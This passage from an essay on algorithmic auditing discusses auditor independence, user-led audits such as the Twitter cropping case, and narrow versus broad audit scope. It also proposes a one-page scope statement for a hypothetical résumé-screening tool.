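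Someone also has to check the vendor's calculations. Godinot and colleagues point to research on cryptographic certificates, which could let a company prove that its system meets a fairness measure on live data without revealing the model. They note that these methods require the company's cooperation and can require a lot of computing.

### Audits by users and affected communities

In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for racial and gender bias before release and found none. Its researchers later measured a modest preference for white people and for women, and in 2021 Twitter stopped most automatic cropping. It then offered prizes to outsiders for finding further harms. The winning entry showed that the software also favoured young and slim faces, which a test of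 race and gender would miss.

Twitter's users could spot the problem because the cropped photographs were on their screens, but a rejected job applicant sees only their own result and can't tell whether similar people got through. An organisation auditing a hiring tool would have to recruit people to submit matched applications or share their results, and it should pay them for their time. It may also need legal advice, because some websites forbid fictitious applications.

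Users' reports can't show how common a failure is, but they give auditors leads. An auditor who hears that a tool rejects people with career breaks can test for it directly.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

When a vendor hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason not to displease it. Brookings recommends that the company pay before it learns the results, have no other financial ties to the auditor, and not learn the details of the tests. It also recommends that auditors control how they publish their findings. HireVue put its audit behind a non-disclosure agreement and, according to Brookings, misrepresented the results in a press release.

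Paying the auditor in advance stops a company from withholding the fee after a bad result, but the auditor may still want to please the company to win next year's contract. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the auditor and billing the company. A weaker option is to limit how long a company can keep the same auditor. Cen and Alur note that under the EU's Digital Services Act, the same auditor can't audit a large online platform for more than ten years in a row.

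Financial auditors also risk their reputations if they miss fraud, as Ernst & Young found after it missed $2 billion of alleged fraud at its client Wirecard, and they can be liable if they help to conceal it. Brookings points out that a company rarely collapses because its hiring tool discriminates, so a lenient auditor may never be found out. Brookings favours making auditors of algorithms liable too, and having a government body check their work.

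Accreditation would set a minimum level of training and ethics. It could also raise prices and exclude the academics and journalists whose outside audits, such as *Gender Shades* and the investigation of COMPAS, have found some of the most important disparities. Regulators can avoid this by requiring accreditation only for legally required audits and leaving everyone else free to test what they like.

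### The case against broader audits

The opposite approach is to keep the scope narrow and do the audit properly. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an accredited, independent auditor checks a system against a public list of requirements and publishes at least part of the result. Each requirement must be specific enough for the auditor to say clearly whether the system meets it. Lam, Lange and colleagues value a "precise and narrow audit scope" because it lets people measure and compare the quality of audits. All six authors are affiliated with BABL AI, a company that has carried out such audits under New York City's law.

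New York's experience supports their concern. The city's law prescribes one simple formula, but more than half of the published audits contained impact ratios that the formula doesn't allow. Auditors who struggle with one formula are unlikely to do better with calibration, intersectional subgroups and a review of the development process. A broad instruction to assess fairness also gives companies more room to publicize only their best results, since an audit could produce 40 figures and no pass mark.

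Broad audits are also easier to pass on paper, because much of the evidence consists of documents that the company writes itself. Narrow audits can share some of this problem. In the version that Lam and colleagues develop, the company does its own testing and the auditor checks the evidence. An auditor who sees only what the company submits can't know what it left out. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors judge other people's tests more impartially than their own, but acknowledge that direct testing may better protect against rubber-stamping.

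Adding to a narrow audit is better than replacing it. A regulator could require everyone to run one fixed calculation, so that results stay comparable, and a few extra tests with equally clear rules. Separate results for each job would be a good start, since the vendor usually has the records already. The expanded audit would still miss some disparities, and readers need to know which ones.

### A scope statement

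The law could require auditors to publish a short statement of what they tested and what they did not. Raji and colleagues suggest a similar datasheet for benchmarks, which would list the groups covered and the products the benchmark suits. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. Writing the statement would take very little work, because the auditor already has the information.

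Companies may object that a list of untested groups invites lawsuits. It might, but they can shorten the list by testing more groups. A bigger danger is that auditors will copy out pages of standard exclusions that nobody reads. A regulator can limit this by giving everyone the same one-page form. For an imagined résumé-screening tool, it might look like this:

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
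| Task | Scoring résumés and passing those with at least 70 points to a recruiter | The vendor's interview-scoring product |
| Groups | Sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations | Age, disability and religion |
| Metric | Impact ratio at the pass mark of 70, with a significance test | Error rates and calibration |
| Outcome variable | None | Whether the managers' ratings used to train the tool were fair |
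| Level of aggregation | All jobs together, and each of 25 positions | Different locations for the same position |
| Part of the process | From application to the recruiter's list | Who saw the job ad, interviews and final hiring |
| Data and period | 18,000 applications to one employer, January to June 2026, version 4.2 of the tool | Other employers, later versions, and race for the 39% of applicants who did not state it |
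| Access | Decision records and test résumés | Source code and training data |

The statement would also identify who chose and paid the auditor, and give the smallest gap the audit was likely to detect. Suppose the tool passes about 40% of applicants, and 1,100 Black and 5,200 white applicants stated their race. Across all jobs, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points. In a typical single position, with 44 Black and 208 white applicants, the gap would have to be about 23 points for the audit to have the same chance of detecting it. An applicant who read the statement would know that "no significant disparity" in one position was weak evidence of equal treatment, and that the audit provided no evidence about age.
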